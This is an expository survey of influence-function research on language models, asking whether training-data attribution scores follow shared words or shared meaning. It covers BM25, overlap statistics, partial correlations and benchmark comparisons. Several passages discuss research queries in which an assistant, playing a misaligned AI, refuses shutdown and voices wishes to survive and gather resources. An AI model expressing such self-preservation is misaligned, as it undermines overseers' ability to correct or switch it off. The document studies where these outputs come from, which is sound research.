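| Other example | Role of "not" | Does the hypothesis follow? | Similarity for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds reading boring and does not like to read | Negation | Yes | 0.34 |
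| Someone finds reading boring and does not hate burying themselves in books | Negation | No, it contradicts the premise | −0.12 |
| A girl "not only" played the piano early but also learned to compose | Part of "not only" | Yes | −0.05 |

A word search would count one shared "not" in each case. The word's gradient score is sizeable and positive where "not" has the same function and the answer is the same, negative where the answer is the opposite, and near zero where "not" isn't a negation. Yeh and colleagues report that "not" was about equally important to the prediction in all four examples, so the differences come from context.

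Which shared word contributes most can also depend on context. One training comment complains that somebody is "too lazy to fix tags" and later says "end it". Its influence on a test comment about a person "too lazy to remember anything" was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. Its influence on a second test comment, which mentions "the lazy days of summer" and uses "end" abusively, was −3.45, of which "end" contributed −3.12. The scores are negative because the training comment is labeled "non-toxic" and the test comments are toxic.

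The embedding layer can only register a match between identical tokens, but later layers shape the gradient that reaches it, and they can reflect how a shared word is used in the sentence. Word overlap between a top-attributed document and the query therefore does not show that the influence is shallow.

These results come from classifiers, and it is unclear how far they apply to models that generate text. Yeh and colleagues attribute the last layer's weakness to gradients that are similar for all examples, so that large positive and negative scores cancel out, but they say this may not hold for generative tasks. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the preference for the first layer. Start and end markers also occur in every input, so the embedding score can show some influence even between texts that share no ordinary words.

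### Overlap within a training example

An earlier experiment on natural language inference is easy to misread as evidence that influential documents share words with the query. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. They traced its predictions on HANS, a diagnostic set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

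One test pair has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training example with the most positive influence has "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. It shares no content words with the test pair, but in both, the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. "Lexical overlap" here means overlap between the premise and hypothesis of a training example, not between the training example and the query.

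Han and colleagues measured this pattern by fitting a curve that related each training example's influence to the word overlap between its two sentences. The most influential examples, whether positive or negative, tended to have the highest overlap, and the effect was about five times as strong for HANS pairs as for ordinary ones. When they added "not" to the hypotheses, overlap mattered much less and negation mattered more. They suspect that the classifier took a shortcut by answering "yes" when the two sentences share many words. They also caution that finding a feature in the top examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model relied on it.

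This result complicates the sceptic's case because the influence did not depend on shared vocabulary. A check for word overlap with the query would have found none, and a researcher might have concluded that the model was reasoning about meaning, even though the procedure the examples shared was a crude trick.

The same study also tested whether influential examples share words with the test input. For each test input, the researchers found the word that most supported the classifier's prediction, then looked at training examples that had the same label and contained that word. In sentiment analysis, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, these examples generally had higher influence. In natural language inference, the trend was the opposite. The view that influence mostly follows shared words thus seems to fit tasks where single words determine the answer much better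 than tasks that depend on how words relate.

The results were sensitive to wording even in the second kind of task. When the researchers deleted the word that most opposed the classifier's prediction from a natural language inference query, only 33 per cent of the ten most influential examples stayed in the top ten on average. When they deleted a word of middling importance, 79 per cent stayed. But deleting an important word can also change what a sentence means, so this doesn't necessarily show that the scores follow words.

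### Common words in a long passage

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give an example from a generative model. Their method avoids the curvature matrix by repeatedly nudging the trained parameters at random and recording whether the losses on a training text and on the query tend to rise and fall together. They applied it to Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant explains that its objective function is to help people.

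Kreer and colleagues conclude that token overlap accounts for much of the influence in small models, as Grosse and colleagues had found. The three most influential passages shared many tokens with the assistant's answer. Full stops in the passages correlated strongly with full stops in the answer, and "service" in a passage correlated with "services" and "serving". In one passage, the words "for" and "to" contributed most of the influence.

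The double sum over tokens helps explain how such ordinary words can dominate. The assistant's answer contains "to" six times, so a passage that contains it twenty times has 120 pairs of matching tokens, each of which can add a little to the total. A passage with one relevant sentence about an assistant's purpose has far fewer pairs that count. Common words therefore have an advantage in long passages unless the curvature correction or another adjustment suppresses them.

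But this is weak evidence about what large models learn. Kreer and colleagues say that both their method and EK-FAC "perform poorly" here, and that neither produced top passages that were easy for a person to interpret. They used a single query, which may not be typical, and scored only 400 training passages. Those passages may well have included nothing about the goals of an AI system, in which case no method could have found a thematic match. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a much smaller Pythia model on random subsets of a dataset and checked how well the scores predicted the resulting losses. The correlation was only 0.11 for their method and 0.22 for EK-FAC.

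When Kreer and colleagues compared single tokens instead of whole passages, the same method found tokens with related meanings. "She" correlated strongly with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives", although the spellings differ in each pair. At least some of the overlap in the top passages therefore seems to come from adding up many tokens rather than from the model representing only words.

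### Surprising words have large gradients

Gradient size also matters. The gradient at the output layer shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a gradient roughly ten times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. If a surprising word occurs in both the query and the document, the two factors of ten multiply, so the pair can contribute roughly a hundred times as much as a pair of well-predicted words.

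Rare words are usually hard to predict, so influence scores tend to give them more weight, as BM25 does. The curvature correction would strengthen this effect in the embedding layer. Only texts that contain a word produce a gradient for its row, so the curvature for a rare word should be low, and dividing by it gives the word more weight. A few rare words shared by the query and a document could therefore outweigh a lot of shared meaning.

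Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, argue that much of this extra weight is an error. They found that influence functions repeatedly pointed to training texts containing tokens with large gradients. When they retrained without these texts, the real effect was often very small and sometimes zero. They also show mathematically that the possible error in the estimate grows with gradient size. In a simple handwritten-digit classifier, the measured error grew in proportion to gradient size.

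Their solution is to scale all token gradients to the same length before summing them into the document's gradient. To test it, they trained models on invented biographies, asked for details such as a person's date of birth, and checked whether the method ranked that person's biography first. With a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters, it did so 94 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the best existing method, which scales each document's gradient as a whole. This suggests that a few tokens with large gradients were masking the rest of the document. Adding an adjustment for whole documents raised the rate to 96 per cent.

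Liu and Yang built a harder test in which the answer shares no text with the relevant document. For example, the document might say that someone was born on a certain festival, while the answer gives the date. Their method again beat the others, but the gain is harder to interpret because leave-one-out retraining identified the expected document as the most influential only about 13 per cent of the time. The document and the question also presumably share the person's name, so the test doesn't remove all overlap between the document and the query.

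They point out that large gradients occur mainly at the start of a text, where the model has little context. When they took a query from the beginning of a training passage, several existing methods easily traced it back to the passage. When the query came from further in, every method except theirs did worse. The existing methods had succeeded earlier because the opening tokens were the same in both texts and had large gradients.

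Surprising tokens can also outscore the ones that matter most. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented rules for sorting objects into queues, then tried to trace its answers to the documents that stated the rules. In one case, the names of the objects got the highest token scores, and the document with the right rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. The model had already learned the outcome well, so the words that stated it had small gradients. After the researchers switched to a loss without the factor $1-p$, the document rose to 12th.

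### Decoys with the query's wording

Yu and colleagues also directly tested whether copying the query's wording can mislead the scores. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model fifty invented functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. The training documents explained the functions in various ways but never used the phrase "the output of", which appeared in queries such as "The output of f2(67) is". For each document, they then added a decoy that copied the query's template but named a different function.

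With one document per function and no decoys, TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents. With decoys, it recovered almost none, regardless of how many documents described each function. EK-FAC's results also got worse. The decoys lacked the one word that identified the function, yet TRAK seems to have ranked them above documents that contained it. BM25 did well on this task because the function names are so distinctive, whereas the gradient scores favoured documents with the query's format and the same next token, as expected from the arithmetic of the output layer.

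It is less clear whether TRAK's high scores for the decoys were wrong. Each decoy ended with the same value as the documents it was paired with, so training on it plausibly makes that value more likely after any text of the form "The output of … is", including the query. The benchmark counts a document as correct only if it states the fact, but other documents can influence the answer too. Comparing the probability of the right answer in models trained with and without the decoys would show whether the high scores reflected a real effect.

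## Where the two views part, and how abstraction gets overstated

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. Some read it as showing that a large model's most influential training texts resemble its output in meaning, not just in keywords. Sindlinger and colleagues cite it for the claim that surface features, not semantic content, drive the influence scores, and give this as a reason for testing influence functions on grammar and facts. But in their discussion of limitations, they also cite it for the idea that influence functions reveal more abstract structures in larger models.

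Both readings have some basis, because the study reports a change with model size. For the shutdown query, all of the smallest model's top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query and were at most vaguely related to it in meaning, while the largest model's top passages shared its theme but few of its words. Sindlinger and colleagues' models are smaller than any of the four in that study, so the surface-feature result is the relevant one for their experiments, but it isn't a fair summary of the whole study. The other reading is also incomplete, because recited quotations were traced to near-identical text at every model size.

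Other citations are too general to show which result they refer to. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, lists the 2023 work among the successful uses of influence functions, under "generalization more broadly".

Sceptics have made doubtful citations too. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores computed for a single output lean towards shared wording, because the query gradient comes from one particular string of tokens, whereas a behaviour such as flattery can be worded in countless other ways. The argument is reasonable, but part of their evidence is weak. They cite Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov for the finding that the most influential examples often overlap heavily with the test input. But the overlap in that experiment was mainly between the two sentences inside each training example, and the results for words shared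 with the test input were mixed.

Nearly everyone agrees that wording matters for names, recited passages and small models. The dispute is over whether, for open-ended answers from large models, passages with a similar theme score highly because of the theme. Several common research practices can make the evidence for abstraction look stronger than it is.

### Choosing the candidate pool by shared words

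A candidate pool chosen by shared words can hide abstract influence, as Grosse and colleagues warn, but it can also exaggerate it. Texts that share many rare words with a query are often about the same subject, so much of the pool may be on topic before anyone computes a gradient. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) overstate this in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* when they say that the word-overlap filter ensures that every passage examined is semantically related to the input, since two texts can share words and little else. But to the extent that the filter does select related passages, it is part of the reason they appear at the top of the list.

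Suppose 70 per cent of the filtered passages are about the query's subject. Even if the influence scores were random, about seven of the top ten would be on topic. The same result would be remarkable in an unfiltered pool where one passage in a thousand is on topic.

The 2023 study contains a small instance of this problem. Its introduction uses three passages to illustrate the claim that the large model's top passages share a theme with the shutdown refusal but few of its words. The figure labels the third passage, the comic dialogue about chronic illness, as coming from the filtered data, but the text describes it alongside the other two without that qualification.

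Filters can also favour documents similar in meaning to the query. Grosse and colleagues mention earlier work that kept only a query's nearest neighbours among the training examples. If nearness is measured using a neural network's representations, documents with similar meaning enter the pool more easily, so finding them at the top of the ranking is weaker evidence of influence.

### Choosing which examples to print

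Readers see only a few of the millions of scored passages, and they tend to remember the most striking. One query was about how a superintelligent agent would produce a large number of paperclips. For this query, Grosse and colleagues printed an essay on self-aware machines that does not mention paperclips. But the top five passages, which they printed in an appendix, include one about an AI that would have an incentive to turn every atom in the universe into paperclips. The researchers say that many of the influential passages discuss this well-known AI safety thought experiment specifically. Those passages share the query's main noun and scenario as well as its theme, so the essay makes the connection look more distant than it was for much of the list.

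The binary search example similarly exaggerates the contrast between models, whose top-ranked passages differ only in degree. The small model's top 100 included real code as well as text that repeats letters, though the code's subject matter was less similar to the query's. The passages that ranked above the Java program for the large model were also code, with if-else statements and a sorting algorithm.

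The researchers' choice of passages did not always favour their conclusion. For the word problem about clips, they skipped five of the small model's passages that merely repeated words such as "add" and printed the legal text about elevator clips, which makes the small model look slightly less superficial than it was. They also say which ranks they chose, but a reader still can't tell from a hand-picked passage what a typical one looks like. Printing ranks fixed in advance, such as 1, 10 and 100 for every query, would avoid the problem.

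### Judging relevance by eye

Whether a match looks superficial or thematic can depend on what the reader expects. In one query, an assistant says it wants to acquire resources, survive, and defend itself against hostile agents. The small model's most influential passage was a jumbled page about Minecraft servers that describes the game's aim as gathering resources, surviving, and defending yourself against the environment and other hostile players. Grosse and colleagues treat this as an overlap of phrases in the context of a role-playing game. If the same page had topped the large model's list, a reader could easily have called it an abstract match, with the wish for survival and resources carrying over from a game to a machine.

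Blind rating would reduce this risk. Raters would see top-attributed passages mixed with random ones and with passages from a plain word search, without knowing which were which. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study saw only influential passages. According to the main text, they received only brief instructions, but these told them that the passages came from a chatbot's training data and might have influenced how it processed the query. The instructions also warned that some connections might be subtle. Workers could answer that a passage was completely irrelevant, and sometimes did, but the instructions encouraged them to look for a link.

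Some of the links workers found were based only on shared words. One query asks where a bullet would go if there were no gravity or air resistance. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model, a worker connected this query to a page about the distance to Nevis and other unrelated matters because both contained terms such as "straight line" and "fly". Another worker linked it to a description of a rowing machine because both used the word "resistance". For the largest model, a worker suggested that a text about photography might be relevant only because photographers take "shots". If links like these count as relevance, a high relevance rate is compatible with either view.

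The rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a word search. If blind raters found 60 per cent of the top-attributed passages relevant and 55 per cent of those from the word search, influence scores would have added very little. If they found only 10 per cent of the word-search passages relevant, the case for abstraction would be much stronger.

Using a language model as the rater would introduce its own bias. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), researchers inserted one sentence at the start of passages that both people and language models had judged irrelevant to a search query. A sentence with the query's words but not its meaning was enough to raise the models' ratings. A sentence that expressed the meaning in other words usually earned a middling rating, and rarely the highest. Ruis and colleagues checked a language model's hits by hand, which would have caught false matches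 but not differently worded answers that the model had missed.

### Leaving out a plain word search

Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Ruis and colleagues compared their rankings with those of BM25 or a similar word search. Grosse and colleagues did compare EK-FAC's top passages with those of plain gradient similarity, but that comparison tests what the curvature correction contributes, so it doesn't show whether EK-FAC finds anything a word search would miss.

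Comparing influence rankings with a word search would be particularly informative across model sizes. A word search doesn't use the language model, so for a given query it returns the same list whether the model has 810 million parameters or 52 billion. If larger models draw on more abstract relations, their influence rankings should move away from this fixed list as the models grow. If the rankings stay equally close to it, the apparent trend toward abstraction would probably come from the choice of examples or from the readers' judgement.

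Grosse and colleagues could presumably have run this check with little extra work, because they already had a word-overlap score for their filter. Without the check, the claim that word overlap fades with model size depends on their descriptions of the passages. The claim may be true, but it is untested in this respect. So is the shutdown result, which had no control on wording. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the same models and training data, or would have to look for the same pattern in other models.

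### Treating "not copied" as "abstract"

Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the answers the assistant gave as a misaligned AI, so they conclude that "the imitation seems to be happening at a high level of abstraction". But there are many possibilities between copying a sentence and generalising from a theme.

The small model's top 20 passages for the shutdown query also shared only short strings with the refusal, with no near-copy among them. If the absence of near-copies were enough to make imitation highly abstract, the small model's imitation would qualify too, yet the researchers present it as the example of superficial matching. The evidence for abstraction in the large model therefore has to come from the thematic passages.

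A model could also assemble the refusal from stock phrases. "I do not consent to", "I would prefer to" and "as long as possible" presumably each occur in a huge number of documents, on subjects such as contracts, medical treatment and holidays. A model that had learned these phrases separately could combine them into a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data, without drawing on any story about wanting to survive. The influence would be spread over so many documents that perhaps none would reach the top of the list. The researchers make a similar point about planning. They found no influential passages about complex plans, which they take as weak evidence that the assistant was not planning, but they add that the ability to plan could come from many examples, none individually prominent.

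### Supporting a statement and contributing to it

A document can support a model's statement without having helped cause it, and it can help cause a statement that it doesn't support. Worledge and colleagues call these two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. A document corroborates a statement if it contains, paraphrases or logically implies it. This depends only on the two texts, so the document need not be in the training data, and it doesn't matter which model made the statement. A document contributes if the model would have behaved differently had it trained without that document.

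Their running example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An encyclopedia entry written after the model was trained supports the answer but cannot have contributed to it. A road atlas in the training data might contribute without supporting it, by making the model more likely to write "kilometres" after a number.

The atlas counts as a contributor because influence scores measure the probability of an exact string. Worledge and colleagues suggest researchers could instead ask whether the meaning of the answer would change. Suppose that, without a certain document, the model would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres". That no longer implies the original figure, so the document contributed to the meaning. If the model would answer "3,475,000 metres", the meaning is the same and the document did not contribute in this sense. An influence score doesn't distinguish these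 cases, since the original wording may have become less likely in both.

Researchers who read the top-attributed documents for relevance are usually judging something close to support, while the score estimates contribution. Even when a document resembles the output and contributed to it, the resemblance may not be why it contributed. The Hal story could have made the shutdown refusal more likely because it is about a machine that faces being switched off, contains polite first-person speech, or includes the phrase "I enjoy".

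Worledge and colleagues consider it undesirable that attribution methods can flag sources whose content is irrelevant to the output. They are right if the goal is to find the origin of a false claim, but a source that looks irrelevant may still be a cause of the output.

### When the shared words are the cause

Lexical overlap is a confound when the researcher wants to know whether a theme influenced the model and the shared words are incidental. In other cases, the words themselves are what the model needed to learn. For example, a model can't learn to answer "Zorald Pfaff" unless the name, or enough of it to reconstruct it, appears somewhere in the training text.

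Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern for an invented substance, "gleem", as for the invented president. Removing every shared word would make this influence disappear, but that would not show that the model had only matched strings, because changing the meaning of the sentence also reduced the score. Researchers therefore have to separate words that carry the content, such as the names, from incidental ones.

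Some evidence also suggests that overlap in small models is real and not an error in the method. The researchers compared scoring methods on the 810-million-parameter model, using a benchmark that estimates what extra training on a passage would do while the model stays close to its present state. EK-FAC agreed with the benchmark better than gradient similarity did, and its top passages had clear word overlap with the queries, while those from gradient similarity had no noticeable relation to them. This suggests that the model had learned largely from texts with the same words. However, the benchmark used only five queries and is not the same as retraining from scratch.

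How much of the influence comes from shared words also depends on what the researcher asks. An influence function for one sentence estimates which training examples made that sentence likely, including its particular wording. To study a general tendency, Kowal and colleagues replace the sentence with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as malice. If lexical overlap then drops, some of the original overlap came from the choice of query rather than from how the model learned the trait.

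### What each view predicts

The view that influence scores follow shared words has two versions. In one, the model learned from meaning, but the scores exaggerate the role of words. In the other, the model learned mainly from texts with the same words. Both versions predict much the same rankings, so researchers cannot distinguish them by rewording or masking documents and scoring them again. They have to change the training data and retrain the model.

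Embedding similarity is an imperfect test of meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even embedding models trained to recognise similar meanings struggle when two texts share most of their words but differ in an attribute or a relation. Within language models, such failures peaked in the middle layers, even though the token being processed was hardest to identify from those layers. The study tested representations, not influence scores, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that influence in the middle layers is independent of wording.

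The predictions below are for open-ended answers from large models, where the views differ most. They describe each view in its pure form, and a real result may well fall between the two. "Baseline" means the score of an unrelated document.

| Question | Control | If scores follow shared words | If scores follow shared meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do top-attributed documents share unusually many words with the query? | Count overlap, against other documents on the same topic | Clearly more, at every model size | Little more, and less as models grow |
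| Would a word search find the same documents? | Rank the same pool with BM25 | Mostly yes | Mostly no |
| Does the score depend on the exact wording? | Paraphrase the document or query | Falls towards the baseline | Stays close to the original score |
| Does influence cross languages? | Translate the document or query | Almost none, apart from names and numbers | A sizeable share remains, especially in larger models |
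| Are shared words enough? | Score a decoy | Close to a genuine match | Close to the baseline |
| Which part of the document matters? | Mask shared words, or compute token-level scores | Shared tokens account for most of the score | Much of the score remains elsewhere in the document |
| Does similar meaning predict influence? | Compare embedding similarity among documents with equal word overlap | It adds little | Documents closer in meaning score higher |
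| Did the model learn from the theme? | Retrain without thematic documents that share few words with the query | Behaviour hardly changes | Behaviour weakens |
| Where does a broad disposition come from? | Trace it across prompts on different subjects | Documents that match each prompt's topic or format | Documents that show the disposition, whatever their subject |

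## Measuring word overlap and comparing influence with plain word search

Counting shared words and running a word search are the easiest controls to apply to a claim of abstract influence. Their results depend on how one measures overlap, and common measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of texts.

### Overlap statistics

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. In the invented example about the query "I do not want to be switched off", the robot story has twelve distinct words, including all eight of the query's, so its Jaccard similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The pump manual has ten distinct words and shares "do", "not" and "off" with the query, which gives 3/15, or 0.20. The prisoner's plea and the recipe share no words with the query and get 0.

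Jaccard similarity misleads when the texts differ in length. A passage with 250 distinct words that quotes the whole query has a similarity of 8/250, or 0.03, which is lower than the pump manual's. Jaccard similarity also gives "to" the same weight as "switched".

Containment is the share of the query's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the document, which removes the penalty for length. The query has seven two-word runs. The robot story contains all of them and scores 1, while the pump manual contains only "do not" and scores 0.14. The choice of n matters. With single words, almost any long passage scores fairly high because it contains "do", "not" and "to". With longer runs, a small edit has a large effect. For example, changing "want" to "wish" alters three of the query's six three-word runs, although the meaning is nearly the same.

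The longest shared span is the number of words in the longest run that occurs in both texts. It is eight for the robot story and two for the pump manual. It is useful for checking whether a model copied a passage, but it ignores how unusual the words are. "Zorald Pfaff" scores two, the same as "of the", and a stock phrase such as "at the end of the day" scores six.

TF-IDF avoids this by giving rare words more weight, as in Grosse and colleagues' filter. In its full form it also counts repetitions, so a document that repeats a word twenty times gets twenty times the credit for it. BM25 limits the credit for repetition and adjusts for length. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, use a version that, apart from a constant that is the same for every document, comes to

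$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\left(\frac{N+1}{N_t}\right)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(t,d)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{L_d}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $N_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f(t,d)$ the number of times $t$ occurs in document $d$, $L_d$ the document's length and $L_{\text{avg}}$ the average length. $k_1$ and $b$ are often set to 1.5 and 0.75. With those values, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once in a document of average length and 1.43 for a word that occurs twice. It never exceeds 2.5. For a word that occurs once in a document four times the average length, the fraction is 0.43.

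In the running example, suppose that "I", "do", "not", "to" and "be" each occur in half of all documents, "want" and "off" in a tenth, and "switched" in one in a thousand. Their weights are 0.69, 2.30 and 6.91. If all four documents are of average length, the robot story scores 15.0 and the pump manual 3.7. But if the program treats "switch" and "switched" as the same word, the manual's score rises to about 10.6. Such details can determine whether a document counts as a strong lexical match, so researchers should report them. Akyürek and colleagues split their texts at spaces, which would make "switch" and "switched" different words. A language model may split "switched" into "switch" and "ed", so that the manual and the query share the token "switch", which a count of whole words would miss.

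BM25 also ignores word order and meaning. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) searched for evidence that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month. The second result put the figure at over 95 million, which does not support the claim, and the third was about a franchise that had sold 26 million units. BM25 can also miss the same fact stated in different words. When the researchers paraphrased their queries by machine, the share of correct top results fell from 83 to 62 per cent.

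### Choosing a comparison set

An overlap figure means little without a baseline, and a random baseline can't show whether influence scores track wording or meaning. Suppose the top 50 documents for a query have an average BM25 score of 14, and 50 documents drawn at random from the candidate pool average 5. Any method that finds documents on the query's subject will also find its vocabulary, so we would expect this gap in either case.

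A better comparison uses documents of similar length on the same topic that did not score highly. If these share 13 words with the query on average, the top-attributed documents share only slightly more than expected for their topic. If they share 7, wording probably plays a larger part. Matching on length matters because long passages contain more of the query's words by chance and, without normalisation, tend to have larger gradients. The topic labels should come from people or from the documents' source, because documents chosen by keyword will share the query's words by construction, and the comparison will hide a real effect of wording.

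One can also correlate the influence ranking with the overlap ranking across the whole candidate pool. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but most documents in a large pool are unrelated to the query, and their order is largely noise. The overall correlation can then be close to zero even if the two methods agree on the top 50. The number of top documents the two rankings share is therefore worth reporting, along with the number expected by chance.

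Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six small models in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. Each model completed 100 prompts on varied subjects. For each completion, the researchers ranked 100,000 documents by word overlap, using BM25, and by estimated influence, using EK-FAC. For OLMo2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11 per cent of their documents, about a hundred times the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Even so, 89 of the 100 most influential documents were not in BM25's top 100.

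The agreement ranged from almost complete to none across queries. An average therefore can't replace running the comparison on the particular query behind a claim. Anders and colleagues also ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so their top lists include both documents that make the completion more likely and ones that make it less likely.

Without the curvature correction, only 1 per cent of the top documents were the same. Grosse and colleagues found the same contrast between EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity in their smallest model. Anders and colleagues' models are too small, and were trained too differently from one another, to show whether the agreement declines as models grow.

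They suggest using BM25 to pick candidates and then re-ranking them by influence, which would save a lot of compute. This has the same drawback as the word-overlap filter in the 2023 study. In their own results, only 28 of the 100 most influential documents were among BM25's top 1,000, so a researcher who kept only those 1,000 would lose the other 72 before computing any influence scores.

### What remains after accounting for overlap

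Relevant documents usually share words with the query, so a correlation between influence and relevance may come entirely from shared words. Partial rank correlation estimates how much of it remains once overlap is held fixed. Suppose a researcher has an influence score $I$, an overlap score $O$ and a blind rater's judgement of relevance $R$ for the same set of documents. The researcher converts each into ranks, computes the three pairwise correlations, and combines them:

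$$r_{IR\cdot O}=\frac{r_{IR}-r_{IO}\,r_{RO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IO}^2)(1-r_{RO}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{IO}\,r_{RO}$ is the correlation we would expect between influence and relevance if overlap were the only link between them. The denominator rescales what is left after subtracting this product, because overlap already accounts for part of the variation in each ranking.

Suppose influence correlates 0.50 with relevance and 0.60 with overlap, and relevance correlates 0.70 with overlap. The partial correlation between influence and relevance, holding overlap fixed, is (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.70) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or 0.08 / 0.57, which is about 0.14. Most of the original 0.50 correlation has disappeared. Holding relevance fixed instead, influence and overlap still correlate at about 0.40, so in this example influence is much more closely related to word overlap than to relevance.

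A partial correlation of 0.14 is also easy to get by chance in a small sample. With 100 rated documents, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.33, so the researcher could not rule out zero. With 1,000 documents, it would run from about 0.08 to 0.20.

The formula over-corrects when overlap is part of the cause, as with the name Zorald Pfaff. Holding the shared name fixed would remove much of the influence that a statement of the fact has. Here it makes sense to leave the words that carry the content out of the overlap score. Researchers would have to choose those words before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick the list that gives the answer they expect.

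The opposite problem arises when the overlap score is a poor measure of the overlap that matters. For example, the score might be the Jaccard similarity between a short query and passages of very different lengths, or a count of whole words for a model that works on tokens. Part of the effect of shared words then remains in the result and looks like an effect of meaning. Suppose that, in the case above, the researcher's overlap score correlates 0.9 with the true overlap and the errors are random. The true correlations with overlap would then be about 0.67 for influence and 0.78 for relevance. The partial correlation would be −0.04 instead of 0.14, so a small error in measuring overlap could account for all of the remaining correlation.

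Correcting for several overlap statistics together reduces this problem. One way is to regress the influence ranks and the relevance ranks on all of the statistics, then correlate the residuals. Another is to compare relevant and irrelevant documents within narrow bands of BM25 score, which does not assume that the effect of overlap is linear. Neither method helps if the raters judged relevance partly by shared words.

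### Contests over factual answers

Researchers have also compared influence scores with BM25, mostly on facts, because the correct documents for a fact can be identified. Akyürek and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2022. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They then gave it prompts such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (answer "piano") and traced its answers back to training sentences. A training sentence counted as correct if it expressed the same fact.

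The study tested only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, because a fact the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient. For each query, it scored the correct sentences, the 100 best matches from BM25, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones. BM25 outperformed TracIn, the gradient method, even though only TracIn had been tuned. The small pool can't explain this result. Leaving out most competing sentences inflates TracIn's score, while BM25's score is exact because the pool contains all of its top matches.

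Akyürek and colleagues then built a second dataset with much less overlap, using about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation had two phrasings. This time TracIn beat BM25, with 99.5 per cent of its top ten results correct, compared with 52 per cent of BM25's. But the facts in this dataset, unlike those in the first, were also completely new to the model, which may explain part of the improvement. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the model was small and gradient methods have since improved, but later researchers reused the Wikipedia dataset.

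Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with plain word search on their 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 factual prompts. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and then all the web passages the model had trained on. They checked whether the top documents stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step, separately on each of the top ten retrieved documents, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and averaged the changes for each query.

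BM25 was clearly better at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's did. Even the Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for TrackStar's choices. This is good evidence that stating a fact and raising the probability the model gives it are different properties. But the test favours gradient methods, because it measures the effect of a single training step, which is close to what a gradient product estimates. It also doesn't show which documents the model learned the fact from during pretraining.

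In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier comparisons favoured BM25 because the correct documents shared so many words with the queries. They used facts about 20 entities and consistently replaced the right answer with a wrong one, such as "Canada" for "Italy", in half of the training examples. A model fine-tuned on this data might then say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. They traced such false answers back to the altered examples, one of which claims that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada.

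The table compares BM25 with the best gradient method in each test. The first measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct document, so a score of 1 means a correct document always came first. Jiao and colleagues' figures are for their 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Measure | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, real facts | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.78 | 0.62 |
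| Akyürek and colleagues, invented entities | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chang and colleagues, Wikipedia sentences | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Chang and colleagues, web passages | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, Wikipedia sentences | Rise in the answer's probability after one step | 0.41% | 0.90% |
| Chang and colleagues, web passages | Rise in the answer's probability after one step | 0.83% | 2.11% |
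| Jiao and colleagues, real facts | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Jiao and colleagues, swapped answers | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Jiao and colleagues, real facts | Correct answers left after removing the top ten examples and retraining (lower is better) | 39% | 29% |
| Jiao and colleagues, swapped answers | False answers left after removing the top ten examples per entity and retraining (lower is better) | 27% | 1% |

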